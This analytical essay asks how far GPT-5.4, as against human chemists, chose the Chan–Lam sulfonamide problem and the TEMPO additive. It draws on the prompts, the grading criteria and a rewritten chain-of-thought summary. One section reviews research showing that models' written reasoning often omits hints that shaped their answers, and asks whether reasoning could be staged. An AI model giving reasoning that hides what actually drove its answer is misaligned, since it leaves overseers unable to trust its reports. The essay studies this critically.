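GPT-5.4's edited reasoning fits the template. The target in its first sentence is already a "process-oriented Chan–Lam C–N method". The alternatives considered at that point, such as using electricity, light or nickel, are other ways of doing much the same coupling, and no passage compares Chan–Lam coupling with a different reaction class. OpenAI's editors may have cut such a passage, or the comparison may have happened in a separate run, so its absence is only moderate evidence.

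That first sentence also specifies less copper, no added ligand (a molecule that binds to the copper and changes how it behaves), air as the oxidant, and a solvent that is water-based or doesn't evaporate easily. These requirements may have come from the prompt or from the model. OpenAI and Jastrzębski both say the reasoning began with "a green-solvent idea". If "greener solvents" was the X in this prompt, people supplied the first idea as well as the reaction. But OpenAI's example has a different X, so the strategy that started OAI-M1-03 remains unknown.

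The request for air as the oxidant, whoever made it, is good evidence that the opening prompt wasn't leading the model towards TEMPO. A chemist who already had an added oxidant in mind would be unlikely to start with air.

The prompts left a lot open. Jastrzębski stresses that the model had no set list of additives or conditions to pick from. In Bayesian optimisation, somebody would have had to list TEMPO as an option first. The model also began with ordinary amines, which are easier partners than sulfonamides, and changed the substrate class later. But Jastrzębski's remark covers only additives and conditions, and the phrase "one of several important reaction classes" strongly suggests that the model was given a menu of reactions.

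### The limits set by the laboratory and by safety

People seem to have fixed the size of the experiment too. In the edited reasoning, GPT-5.4 drafts plans about ligands, copper salts, oxidants and bases, and nearly all of them have a first round of 5,000 reactions (500 substrate pairs under ten conditions) and a second round of 4,800. The figure 4,800 wouldn't recur across such different plans by chance, so the prompts, or the software around the model, presumably set a budget of about 5,000 reactions per round.

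Jastrzębski adds that the model took account of how Maria Lab doses liquids, which concentrations it can store and what its instruments can measure. It dropped some ideas because they looked awkward to run or hard to interpret. Even an important topic would therefore have been a poor answer to the prompt if it needed different equipment. According to the supporting information by Rzymkowski and colleagues, the reactions ran in plastic plates with 96 small wells, covered with aluminium foil, mostly at 60 °C. Chan–Lam coupling suits such plates because it needs only mild heat and a little air, whereas a reaction that needs hydrogen at high pressure would be hard to run in them.

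For safety, OpenAI also deliberately restricted the work to legitimate medicinal chemistry, and it describes the problem as "improving a known coupling reaction" for making drug-like molecules. The experiments involved no toxins or chemical weapons, and nobody asked the model to design a harmful compound. OpenAI had also built the system to refuse harmful requests, and the UK AI Security Institute had helped evaluate the model. Chemists reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the equipment.

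This restriction was sensible, because it would be a bad idea for an automated laboratory to make whatever a language model suggests. But if "a known coupling reaction" was part of the restriction from the start, it set the field and also limited the available reaction classes to couplings. Alternatively, OpenAI may have chosen those words in June, when it knew which reaction had worked. It advises other researchers to "choose a problem space with clear scientific value", which leaves that choice to the researchers.

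### From thousands of proposals to four

OpenAI describes the selection in its announcement as a single pass from thousands of proposals to four. The preamble to the edited reasoning shows a longer process:

1. Chemists write prompts from the template, and GPT-5.4 answers them with research proposals.
2. GPT-5.4 scores the proposals, following a grading prompt that people wrote. The criteria include tractability and novelty.
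3. Chemists read a shortlist of the highest-ranked proposals, keep a few and suggest how to develop them.
4. GPT-5.4 works on those proposals in a new phase, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

OAI-M1-03 went through three phases, each ending with a human review, so chemists chose among proposals three times before this one reached the laboratory. OpenAI doesn't say whether "thousands" covers all three phases.

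A problem is tractable, roughly, if the laboratory can run the experiment and interpret the result, and novel if nobody has already done it. A problem can meet both criteria even if nobody needs the answer. OpenAI introduces the two criteria with "such as", so the grading prompt may also have included importance. But OpenAI calls the reaction classes "important", which suggests that people had made at least part of that judgement when they drew up the list.

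Molecule.one also had a reason to favour problems it could finish quickly. Byrski told XYZ that the company's June 2024 roadmap scheduled its AI's first discovery for the first quarter of 2026. The project's first prompt went out on 4 March, less than four weeks before the quarter ended. The target date may have influenced the list of reactions, though that is a guess. If it did, it would have favoured tractable problems, as a tractability score would.

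The weights in a grading prompt can decide which proposal wins. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal gets 9 out of 10 for tractability and 4 for novelty, and another gets 5 and 9. If the two criteria count equally, the averages are 6.5 and 7, and the more novel proposal wins. If tractability counts double, the averages become 7.3 and 6.3, and the more tractable one wins. GPT-5.4 would have given the same scores in both cases, so the person who set the weights would have determined the winner, perhaps without reading it.

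### Why the numbers can't say who chose

Measuring each party's share of the choice by how many proposals it eliminated may be misleading. The companies haven't published enough figures to make that count, so this example uses invented numbers. Chemists list ten reaction classes and eight strategies, which gives 80 prompts. They run each prompt 50 times, because a language model gives a somewhat different answer each time, and get 4,000 proposals. GPT-5.4's ranking cuts these to a shortlist of 40, and the chemists choose 4.

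The ranking cut the proposals from 4,000 to 40, and the chemists cut those to 4. The ranking therefore made 99% of the rejections. Counting the number of times each halved the pile gives the chemists a larger share, but the ranking still did about 6.6 halvings to their 3.3. On these figures, the AI seems to have done most of the choosing.

But the factor of 100 depends on how many proposals the model writes. If the chemists run each prompt 500 times and keep the shortlist at 40, the ranking's factor rises to 1,000. Most of the additional proposals might be near-copies of earlier ones, and discarding copies takes no judgement about chemistry.

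The count also leaves out the narrowing the chemists did when they chose the list. If they knew of 100 reaction classes and listed ten, they narrowed the options by another factor of 10. That brings the human total to a factor of 100, the same as the ranking in the original case. The pile of proposals doesn't show this earlier narrowing, because nobody generated a proposal for the other 90 classes.

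Exact totals of 4,000 proposals, 40 shortlisted and four selected wouldn't show who chose Chan–Lam coupling. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 proposals concern the reaction. If 30 of the 40 on the shortlist do too, the ranking has raised its share from 10% to 75%, and chemists picking four proposals at random would include it 99.8% of the time. If only one of the 40 does, the ranking has lowered its share to 2.5%, and a random pick would include it 10% of the time. If the reaction still reaches the laboratory in that second case, the chemists probably chose it deliberately.

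### Who chose Chan–Lam coupling?

One reading fits most of what the companies have said. On this reading, chemists listed important reaction classes, including Chan–Lam coupling, and some strategies, then combined the classes with the strategies in the template. GPT-5.4 wrote proposals for all the combinations and ranked them. Some of the Chan–Lam proposals ranked well, and chemists kept one of them through three reviews.

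On this reading, "one of several important reaction classes" describes the whole project, and "improving Chan–Lam coupling for process chemistry" describes the prompt that led to OAI-M1-03. Jastrzębski can say "we set the goal" because his chemists wrote that prompt. Byrski told XYZ that the system evaluated four hypotheses "addressing different scientific problems", which also fits if the other three came from other reactions on the list.

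Jastrzębski calls Chan–Lam coupling the goal and mentions no other reaction, which would be odd if it were just one entry on a list. It is unclear whether proposals about different reactions ever competed. The chemists may have ranked each reaction class separately and taken the best proposal from each, in which case a Chan–Lam proposal was certain from the beginning to be tested in the laboratory. Or all four proposals may concern Chan–Lam coupling, and "different scientific problems" may mean different weaknesses of that reaction. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the reactions in the other three proposals.

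Saying that the AI "picked the research area" gives it too much credit, even on the reading that reconciles most of the statements. On that reading, people listed the reaction and wrote the scoring criteria, GPT-5.4 wrote good proposals about the reaction and scored them, and people made the final selection. The model may well have influenced which of the listed reactions reached the laboratory. But the evidence that people gave the model Chan–Lam coupling as an option is much stronger than any evidence that the model found it.

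The scientific papers don't help with this. In the preprint, Rzymkowski and colleagues explain the choice of sulfonamides and TEMPO by chemical arguments, in the usual "we" of a research team, and describe neither the prompts nor the ranking. Their supporting information covers laboratory procedures, tables of conditions and spectra. They withhold the method for estimating yields as confidential but offer to share it privately on request, and they make no such offer for the prompts. A chemist could repeat the TEMPO reaction by hand from these documents, but nobody outside the two companies could repeat the selection that led to it. That would take at least four things that remain unpublished:

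- **The full prompts.** They would show whether Chan–Lam coupling was in the first prompt of 4 March, which strategy came with it, and whether people or the model asked for a greener solvent.
- **The reaction classes on offer.** A list of three would leave the model much less to choose from than a list of fifty. It also matters whether the list came from a chemist or from GPT-5.4.
- **The complete grading criteria and their weights.** If importance was among them, GPT-5.4 did at least judge which problems were worth solving, though by a standard that people had set.
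- **The rejected shortlist.** If it contained strong proposals about several other reactions, the chemists chose Chan–Lam coupling when they picked from it. If nearly everything on it was about Chan–Lam coupling, either the ranking had favoured the reaction or the prompts had asked for little else, and only the prompts could show which.

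## How the model moved from solvents to primary sulfonamides

The choice of primary sulfonamides is the strongest evidence that GPT-5.4 chose part of its own problem. OpenAI says the model identified them independently, Byrski gave Buntz a similar account, and nobody at either company has said that a chemist suggested them. The only detailed record of the choice is the rewritten chain of thought, so the case depends heavily on what kind of document that is.

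### What the rewritten chain of thought can show

OpenAI published a "rewritten summary" of the model's chain of thought, the text it wrote while working towards an answer. Jastrzębski calls the summary "abridged" and counts 9,574 words in it. Neither OpenAI nor Jastrzębski explains who or what rewrote the text, or how long the original was. The summary covers only OAI-M1-03, which OpenAI considers the most promising of the four proposals. The laboratory disproved one of the others, and it would be useful to know whether the reasoning behind that one looked just as good.

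GPT-5.4 wrote thousands of proposals, and the chemists looked at several of the highest-ranked ones after phase 1. The summary presents a single train of thought, which OpenAI may have taken from one successful run or merged from several. The choice of sulfonamides was a stable judgement of the model's if most runs arrived at it, but if only one run in five hundred did, much of the choice was made when the ranking and the chemists' review selected that run.

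Even an unedited chain of thought can omit important factors that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines written reasoning as faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer, even if it doesn't record every calculation inside the network.

Researchers often test for this by putting a suggested answer, or hint, in the prompt, finding the cases where it changed the model's answer, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such tests in 2025. Some of the hints contained information that the model had supposedly received without authorisation. With these hints, Claude's reasoning was faithful 41% of the time and that of R1, a Chinese model, 19%. Across the tests, unfaithful reasoning was substantially longer on average than faithful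 reasoning, so long, detailed reasoning is not necessarily faithful.

If a prompt had mentioned sulfonamides in passing, as an example of a difficult substrate, the mention could have acted much like a planted hint. The model could have taken up the suggestion without writing that down, or an editor could have cut the line, and the published summary would look the same. Without the prompts, nobody can check whether the word "independently" is accurate.

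Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since any account in words has to compress what the network did. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. This is a fair defence of written reasoning in general, but it doesn't help much here, because leaving out a chemist's suggestion would give the model too much credit whether the omission is called unfaithful or incomplete.

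There are also reasons to trust the record. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. Working out volumes and concentrations for 5,000 reactions is probably such a task, but choosing a topic may not be, since a model could settle on one early and then write a justification. Faithfulness also varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open-weight models in which it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so no general figure can tell us how faithful GPT-5.4 was in March 2026. It seems unlikely that the model deliberately staged its reasoning, because the models in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* rarely managed to follow instructions about how to write theirs, though an editor could easily have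 staged it.

Two features of the summary make it more credible. First, it includes embarrassing material, such as a solvent idea that came to little and an early decision to leave out the substrates that OpenAI later praised the model for finding. Someone writing a success story would have been tempted to cut both. Second, readers can check its chemistry against published papers. What it attributes to Gandhi and colleagues, including the behaviour of particular bases, matches their article.

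The summary is therefore good evidence of which ideas and papers the model used, fairly good evidence of their order, and weak evidence of why it chose one idea over another.

### Greener solvents, less copper and boric acid

GPT-5.4 started with a version of Chan–Lam coupling that used ordinary amines and was meant for manufacturing. Its first candidate for a greener solvent was a deep eutectic solvent, a mixture that melts at a much lower temperature than any of its ingredients. The model cited a 2023 study by Cicco and colleagues, who ran the coupling at room temperature in a mixture of choline acetate and urea, without an added ligand, and showed that the method could be recycled and scaled up.

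But that recipe used 20 mol% copper, needed careful drying and relied on potassium tert-butoxide, a strong base. A base pulls a hydrogen ion off the nitrogen, which makes the nitrogen more reactive. Strong bases can also damage other parts of a molecule, so chemists avoid them when they can. According to OpenAI's summary, these drawbacks led the model to change its target from a "green" solvent to a reaction that needs little copper and no base.

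The model then found a more specific idea in a computational study. When the ring moves from boron to copper, the boron ends up as boric acid, B(OH)3. The calculations suggested that this by-product might stabilise the copper intermediates and help the reaction run without a base. The calculated energy barriers were 26.4 kilocalories per mole for the transfer of the ring and 25.4 for the later steps that form the product. Because these are so close, the later steps would soon limit the reaction rate if a promoter sped up only the transfer. GPT-5.4 treated the idea as unproven, noting that boric acid might instead make the amine less reactive or change how well the copper dissolved.

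The model dropped several other ideas at this stage, including sulfonamides. The only reason given in the summary is that they "seem likely to complicate product assignment" (working out what a reaction has made).

The summary doesn't elaborate on the problem, but sulfanilamide, an old antibacterial drug, illustrates it. The molecule has one NH2 group on its sulfonamide end and another on its ring. Attaching a phenyl ring to either NH2 group gives a product with a mass of about 248, so a mass spectrometer can't distinguish the two products by mass alone. Thousands of results like that would be hard to interpret.

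The first full plan therefore crossed 50 boronic acids with 10 ordinary amines, with and without added boric acid. A follow-up would lower the copper from about 5 mol% to 0.25 mol%. The model defined success as broad activity with no more than 1 to 2 mol% copper and no strong base, not as high yields on easy substrates.

### The pivot to sulfonamides

GPT-5.4 then dropped ordinary amines from its plan because "base-free Chan–Lam methods already exist", which left only a weak research gap. Primary sulfonamides offered a clearer one. The model cited Gandhi and colleagues, who had counted just 19 earlier examples and found that results still varied greatly from one sulfonamide to another.

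The model also revised its assessment of identifying the products. Each added ring increases a sulfonamide's mass. Benzenesulfonamide, the simplest aromatic case, has a mass of about 157, which rises to 233 with one added phenyl ring and 309 with two. The spectrometer can easily separate these masses, so the laboratory could measure over-reaction in every well. The model dealt with the remaining sulfanilamide problem by excluding substrates with extra N–H sites.

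The argument about mass resolves the earlier objection, but it is hardly a reason to prefer sulfonamides. Anilines, which were in the first plan, also have two hydrogens on the nitrogen, and their single and double products differ in mass in the same way. If the summary gives the real reasons at all, the main reason must have been the shortage of earlier examples.

The reasons closely match the two ranking criteria that OpenAI names, novelty and tractability. A small literature suggests novelty, and products that an instrument can tell apart make a project tractable. The prompts may have described to GPT-5.4 what would score well. Or the model may have produced many kinds of reasons over thousands of runs, and the ranking discarded proposals whose reasons didn't fit the criteria. Either way, the people who wrote the grading prompt influenced which reasons survived, even if none of them had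 sulfonamides in mind.

OpenAI calls sulfonamides a "high-value" class, and Rzymkowski and colleagues write in the preprint that sulfonamides were selected for "their prevalence in medicinal chemistry" and their physical and chemical properties. The summary of phase 1 gives neither reason when it explains the pivot. Scientific papers often give tidier reasons than the ones that started the work, so the mismatch isn't suspicious in itself. The model may also have taken the value of sulfonamides for granted, since the paper it was relying on opens with that point. Still, deciding that a problem matters is a large part of choosing one, and the record contains no sign of GPT-5.4 doing so at this point.

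### The study that supplied the gap

Gandhi and colleagues were a team from Princeton, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Johnson & Johnson, led by Abigail Doyle and two Johnson & Johnson chemists. They wanted conditions that medicinal chemists could expect to work on an unfamiliar sulfonamide. They suspected that earlier methods generalised badly because chemists had tested them on molecules that were too similar to one another. When they plotted sulfonamides on a map that placed similar structures close together, the ones that chemists had already coupled were in one corner.

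The chemists chose their own test molecules more systematically. An algorithm sorted an in-house collection of sulfonamides from Johnson & Johnson's drug business into six clusters, and the chemists picked from each roughly in proportion to its size. That gave them 22 sulfonamides for the main experiments, and they set aside another 22 to test the results.

The largest batch of experiments, 3,072 of the 3,904 reactions, combined sulfonamides with two boronic acids, four copper catalysts, four solvents, and five bases or none. The choice of base made a large difference. The most reliable conditions used potassium carbonate or potassium phosphate in 1,2-dichloroethane, a chlorinated solvent. For work at a normal laboratory scale, the team switched to potassium tert-butoxide in ethanol with a little water, under pure oxygen, because this recipe was less likely to add a second ring. They used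 it for the last step in making ODM-203, an antitumour agent, with a yield of 58%.

For 16 of the 22 sulfonamides in the main set, the most general conditions did not give the highest yield, so the team trained a neural network to recommend conditions for each sulfonamide. Two of the molecules they had set aside gave yields of 0% and 18% under the standard conditions, and both gave more than 60% under conditions the network suggested.

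Gandhi and colleagues conclude that they filled "a previously outstanding gap". The 19 examples describe the field before their paper, so citing that number as evidence of a remaining gap is a mistake. GPT-5.4 didn't quite make that mistake, because it acknowledged that the study had established broader conditions and looked for what was still unsatisfactory about them. For a manufacturer, the remaining problems were a chlorinated solvent in one recipe and a strong base with a volatile solvent in the other.

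The paper also suggests future work on sulfonamides that bind to copper and on substrates of varying acidity. For its phase 1 plan, GPT-5.4 instead returned to its original aim of using less copper in a more practical solvent, and applied that aim to the new substrates.

### The plan at the end of phase 1

Sulfonamides are weak nucleophiles, so leaving out the base looked much less promising than it had with amines. The model added fluoride salts because caesium fluoride had worked as a base for Gandhi and colleagues, and it kept boric acid as a possible promoter. The question became whether fluoride and boric acid would work together with little copper.

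To test that, the laboratory has to run the reaction with each additive alone, with both and with neither. Suppose the yield is 4% with neither, 6% with boric acid and 14% with fluoride. If the additives work separately, their gains of 2 and 10 points should add, giving about 16% with both. A yield of 30% would suggest that they help each other, and 9% that they interfere. An earlier draft of GPT-5.4's plan included all four runs at low copper. The plan at the end of phase 1 left out the run with neither additive, so the laboratory would have had no baseline for this calculation. The plan kept the test of boric acid alone, even though it might fail, to help tell cooperation from two separate effects.

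The model also found a flaw in its experimental design. The experiment was meant to test whether excess sulfonamide would reduce over-reaction, but the first version varied only the amount of boronic acid. The model corrected this by swapping the two concentrations, 20 and 30 millimolar, so that each reactant was in excess once while the total concentration stayed the same.

The model was less careful in reading the literature. According to the summary, boric acid had "only computational support" in amine coupling. But Rzymkowski and colleagues credit Vantourout, Watson and co-workers with showing, in a 2017 spectroscopic study, that boric acid can improve copper turnover, at least when the boron partner is a boronic ester. The model cited that group's work only in phase 2. Jastrzębski admits that the chemical reasoning is "sometimes unclear or simplistic", and here the apparent gap in the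 literature was partly due to the model missing relevant work.

At this point the plan included no TEMPO or other added oxidant. If the laboratory had run it, the experiment would have been about boric acid and fluoride.

### Finding a gap and posing a problem

A sceptic would say that GPT-5.4 found its problem already described in the literature. Gandhi and colleagues had done the hard part by noticing a poorly explored area of a popular reaction and confirming the gap with a literature search. On this view, a reader of their paper who decides to work on primary sulfonamides makes a sensible choice, but Gandhi and colleagues deserve the credit for identifying the problem.

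By that standard, few chemists pose problems either, because most projects begin with a shortcoming in someone else's paper. Chemists had been saying for years that Chan–Lam coupling is unpredictable, and Gandhi and colleagues narrowed that complaint to one type of molecule. GPT-5.4 narrowed it further, to whether the sulfonamide reaction could work with a twentieth of the copper and without a strong base or a chlorinated solvent. As far as the published record shows, nobody gave the model their paper. It also rejected a complete plan of its own because the idea wasn't new enough.

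In principle the second argument seems right. A problem can be original even when its parts have already been published, and the question GPT-5.4 had posed by the end of phase 1 was different from the one in the paper. The difficulty is that after phase 1, the chemists suggested keeping the substrates and having the model explore different reaction conditions. The table compares the bench recipe from the earlier study, the main low-copper conditions in GPT-5.4's plan, and the best recipe the project found.

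| | Gandhi and colleagues | GPT-5.4's plan after phase 1 | Best recipe with TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 20 mol% | 1 mol% | 20 mol% |
| Base | Potassium tert-butoxide | Potassium or caesium fluoride | Potassium carbonate |
| Main solvents | Ethanol with a little water | DMSO or propylene carbonate, with water | Diglyme and DMA |
| Additive | None, but run under oxygen | Boric acid | TEMPO |

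Almost everything in the middle column is gone from the final recipe, which returns copper to the level in the earlier study and omits boric acid, fluoride and propylene carbonate. The substrate class was the part of phase 1 that lasted, because chemists chose to keep it. Gandhi and colleagues had already published that class.

GPT-5.4 probably chose primary sulfonamides itself, since the summary shows that it first rejected them, which would be odd if a prompt had pointed it towards them. Most earlier laboratory systems did not make this choice, because people usually fixed the substrates for them. But primary sulfonamides were a known weakness of the reaction, and people had probably given the model that reaction. The more original question it built on this weakness never became the project's main experiment.

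## How oxidants and TEMPO entered the plan

The plan moved away from boric acid and fluoride after the chemists' first steering prompt, which OpenAI paraphrases as a suggestion to keep the same substrates and have the model "explore different reaction conditions".

The chemists' request left few alternatives, because once the two partners are settled, only a few parts of a Chan–Lam recipe can still change, including the oxidant. GPT-5.4 began phase 2 with seven options: the copper source, leaving out the base, other forms of the boron partner, electricity, light, ligands and added oxidants. It quickly ruled out other boron partners, because they would change a substrate, and electricity and light, because they would create a different kind of reaction. Nothing in the published record suggests that a chemist pointed it towards oxidants.

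### Nine branches

GPT-5.4 then worked through nine branches, each ending in a laboratory plan. The first round of each plan allowed only ten conditions, including controls, so adding a new candidate usually meant dropping an old one.

| Branch | What the plan varied | Why GPT-5.4 moved on | Conditions with TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ligands, two of the runs with an oxidant | Copper salts offered a cleaner test | 1 of 10 |
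| 2 | Copper salts, with and without acetate | The weak nitrogen and the unwanted second ring remained | None |
| 3 | Ligands, two of the runs with a peroxide | Peroxides kept turning up as a side test, so oxidants seemed to deserve their own study | None |
| 4 | Oxidants | The unwanted second ring remained | 1 of 10 |
| 5 | Diols | There was little precedent | None |
| 6 | Ligands that hold copper at two or three points | The effects of the base were still tangled together | None |
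| 7 | Bases | Ligands seemed a more direct way to change the copper | None |
| 8 | Four ligands, each with and without TEMPO | It overlapped with the other ligand plans | 4 of 10 |
| 9 | Oxidants at low copper | Kept as the plan that closed phase 2 | None |

The most unusual branch involved diols, molecules with two –OH groups, which bind boronic acids reversibly. GPT-5.4 proposed that diols might hold the acid and release it slowly, so that fewer sulfonamides would gain a second ring. It also identified a risk that a diol might bind to the copper and stop the reaction.

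The model had no laboratory results at this stage, so failed experiments could not be its reason for dropping a branch. It usually moved on because another variable seemed likely to give results that were easier to interpret, or because a plan overlapped with one it already had. The concern about overlap suggests it was trying to build a set of distinct proposals. It returned to ligands four times but still chose oxidants over them.

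GPT-5.4 chose oxidants on similar grounds. It had read the study by Han and colleagues in which the yield depended heavily on oxygen, and it had precedents from related couplings in which other chemists had used peroxides or manganese dioxide. But at the last branch, its stated reason for choosing the oxidant was that it gave the "cleaner question". A chemist could fairly object that the option easiest to interpret isn't always the one most likely to improve the reaction.

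### TEMPO in and out of the plans

TEMPO first appears in the plan for branch 1, in a single condition with the ligand phenanthroline. OpenAI's summary describes it as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". A mechanistic probe is something chemists add to learn how a reaction works. TEMPO traps other radicals, so if a reaction slows down when TEMPO is present, or if fragments of a substrate attach to it, radicals are probably involved. Chemists who use TEMPO this way don't expect more product, and often expect less.

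In branch 3 the model considered a more useful role for TEMPO, which might help restore the copper. Copper and nitroxyls, the family of radicals that includes TEMPO, were known to work together in air, even with nitrogen compounds and water present. But the model judged the direct evidence from Chan–Lam coupling "weak" and went back to ligands.

TEMPO returned in branch 4 as one of seven oxidants, but the follow-up experiment had places only for the best inorganic oxidant, the best peroxide, and benzoquinone (a mild organic oxidant). TEMPO is neither inorganic nor a peroxide, so even if it had performed best in the first round, it would have been left out of the second unless someone changed the plan.

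TEMPO had its largest role in branch 8, which would have used it in 2,000 of 5,000 reactions. GPT-5.4's plan included a follow-up comparing TEMPO with benzoquinone. If both raised the yield, slow restoration of the copper was probably limiting the reaction. If benzoquinone raised the yield and TEMPO lowered it, the reaction probably depended on radicals that TEMPO was trapping. By then the model had also found an older example of TEMPO in Chan–Lam coupling, which raised its assessment of the idea's feasibility.

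The plan that closed phase 2 no longer included TEMPO. Its six oxidants were NMO (a mild amine oxide), benzoquinone, Selectfluor, hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and ammonium persulfate. GPT-5.4 used the tenth condition to test NMO again in a different solvent. It had set aside ligand and "radical-mediator" experiments because they overlapped with earlier plans, and TEMPO seems to have been dropped with them.

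The published version of the plan that the chemists carried forward from phase 2 did not include TEMPO, the additive the project became known for. Their second steering prompt asked the model to keep the plan's "backbone structure" and "polish small design choices".

GPT-5.4's first revision in phase 3 kept the same six oxidants. On the next pass, the model replaced two of them because hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and persulfate would all show much the same effect of a harsh oxidant. It dropped hydrogen peroxide, which gives off gas and can react with the solvent DMSO, and Oxone, which adds a lot of salt. It added TBHP, an organic peroxide, and TEMPO in their place.

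GPT-5.4's stated reason for including TEMPO came from an electrochemical study by Walker and colleagues, who had used a mediator to speed up the oxidation of copper(I). A mediator carries electrons from one substance to another and can be reused. If TEMPO worked this way, it would repeatedly carry electrons from the copper to oxygen from the air, so a small amount would be enough. This probably explains why GPT-5.4 specified only 20 mol% of TEMPO but a full equivalent of the other oxidants. Each reaction would have contained 1 micromole of sulfonamide and 0.2 micromoles of TEMPO.

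Even then, the model had not come round to the idea. In its last review before the final plan, TEMPO "remains only a probe".

Whoever rewrote the reasoning presumably knew that TEMPO had worked best, and may have kept more of the passages about it than about other additives. The published version may therefore exaggerate how often the model returned to TEMPO. The doubts are more trustworthy because they don't support OpenAI's account.

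### The hypothesis

In the final hypothesis, GPT-5.4 proposed that with 1 mol% copper or less, air reoxidizes the copper too slowly for some pairs of substrates. A mild oxidant should help those pairs react without destroying much boronic acid. Pairs that the oxidant didn't help probably had a different problem, such as slow transfer of the ring from boron to copper.

At two copper(II) atoms per product molecule, a 30% yield from 100 sulfonamide molecules uses copper(II) 60 times. With 20 mol% copper, there are 20 copper atoms, so on average each is used three times and must be restored to copper(II) twice. With 1 mol%, there is only one atom, and it must be restored 59 times on average. Air may therefore be much too slow at restoring copper(II) for the 1 mol% reaction, even if it is fast enough at 20 mol%.

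The model noted that in one comparison by Gandhi and colleagues, extra oxygen had slightly raised the yield but also produced more molecules with a second ring. It therefore didn't assume that more oxidation would be better, and planned to measure the side products in every reaction, including phenol and biaryl, which forms when two rings from the boronic acid join.

In its hypothesis at the end of phase 2, GPT-5.4 named NMO and benzoquinone as the mild oxidants it expected to rescue the reaction. That plan did not include TEMPO. In the laboratory, NMO made little difference and benzoquinone lowered the yield.

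### The ten conditions and what they separate

| Conditions | Number | What they were meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mol% copper in air, with lutidine or caesium fluoride as the base | 2 | How well each pair couples when copper is plentiful, and whether the base matters |
| 1 mol% copper in air | 1 | The baseline for every oxidant |
| 2 mol% copper in air | 1 | Whether a little more copper does the same job as an oxidant |
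| 1 mol% copper with NMO, benzoquinone or Selectfluor | 3 | Whether oxidants other than peroxides restore the copper cleanly |
| 1 mol% copper with TBHP or ammonium persulfate | 2 | What harsher, radical-forming oxidants do |
| 1 mol% copper with TEMPO in air | 1 | Whether TEMPO acts as a mediator or traps radicals |

All the conditions with 1 or 2 mol% copper used caesium fluoride as the base. GPT-5.4 also kept the total volume the same and balanced the solvents, so that differences in yield wouldn't be due to water content.

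Suppose one pair yields 6% with 1 mol% copper in air, 15% when the laboratory adds NMO, and 7% with 2 mol% copper and no NMO. Doubling the copper barely helps, so NMO must be doing something that more copper can't. If 2 mol% copper had also given 15%, a shortage of catalyst would have been the more likely problem under the plan.

GPT-5.4 seems to have overestimated the strength of that second inference. If air reoxidises the copper too slowly, most of the copper is present as copper(I). Doubling the copper then doubles the number of atoms that can react with oxygen, so the yield might roughly double even though reoxidation by air still limits the reaction. A good result with 2 mol% copper would therefore fit the hypothesis and the alternative about equally well.

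The TEMPO condition had a different weakness, which was that GPT-5.4 had not listed the eventual result as a possibility. It wrote that more product would suggest a mediator, while less product and fewer side products would suggest that TEMPO was trapping radicals or blocking the catalyst. The laboratory found both more product and less oxidative deboronation.

For the second round, GPT-5.4 planned to test 300 of the most informative pairs under 16 conditions, using "the best mild oxidant" and the best harsher one. It did not put TEMPO in either group, so even with a good result, TEMPO would have reached the second round only if someone had decided to count it as a mild oxidant.

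### Did the model think TEMPO would work?

According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.4 suggested that "mild oxidants, including TEMPO, could improve the reaction", which the chemists found surprising. Byrski gave Buntz a more confident version of the hypothesis, that "TEMPO-like mild oxidants will help with yield and side products".

Jastrzębski writes that the model was "initially doubtful that TEMPO would help the reaction" and wanted it for scientific understanding rather than higher yields.

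OpenAI's first sentence is defensible because of the word "could": the final plan did test TEMPO and allowed that it might raise the yield. Byrski's version is harder to defend because it makes TEMPO the main idea, as if the model had predicted the result. The hypothesis in the published reasoning was about low copper and slow oxidation by air, and the model considered NMO and benzoquinone the most promising additives.

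The preprint has the same problem. Rzymkowski and colleagues write that TEMPO "was selected among others as a promising candidate", partly because chemists knew it could alter copper's oxidation state. This rationale is reasonable, and parts of it appear in the model's reasoning, but the model did not describe TEMPO as promising.

Jastrzębski's account fits the record best, although he says "initially" and the doubt lasted through the final review. Only experiments could have removed it. He is also probably right that the model combined two familiar uses of TEMPO, with copper in other oxidations and as a test for radicals in Chan–Lam coupling. Both uses appear in the reasoning for branch 8.

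An expert consulted by XYZ makes the strongest claim for the model, calling the TEMPO proposal "as surprising as Move 37", a famous move by Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The comparison fits how people reacted, but the two systems made their choices differently. AlphaGo played Move 37 because its calculations favoured it, whereas GPT-5.4 included TEMPO in a list of six oxidants and rated others higher.

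### Engineered serendipity

Jastrzębski calls what happened "engineered serendipity". A laboratory that can run thousands of reactions at once can test doubtful ideas alongside the likeliest ones. He thinks that with fewer experiments, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and never made the discovery.

Testing many unlikely ideas can work because the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number tested. Suppose a chemist has ten ideas, each with an independent 5% chance of success. Testing three gives a 14% chance of finding at least one that works, while testing all ten gives 40%. By testing them all, the chemist also avoids having to know in advance which one is good.

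Molecule.one also uses the phrase when it markets its laboratory to drug companies. *Deep-Learning-Guided Chemical Space Enables Rapid, Single-Iteration Hit Identification* describes two searches for molecules that bind to a protein. Software picked the first candidates, and the company then made close relatives of them from building blocks that it could reuse cheaply. In the first search, the most potent molecule was one of the relatives. In the second, nine of the ten molecules that bound were relatives. The second result is hard to interpret because the case study doesn't give the share of relatives among the 1,152 molecules the company tried to make. If relatives made up 90% of that total, chance alone would produce about nine out of ten.

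Each company's account of TEMPO makes its own product look good. OpenAI's model deserves the credit if it had a brilliant idea, but much of the credit goes to Molecule.one's laboratory if the model made a doubtful guess that worked out only because of thousands of experiments. Jastrzębski's version is therefore worth checking, but the published reasoning supports him on the main point.

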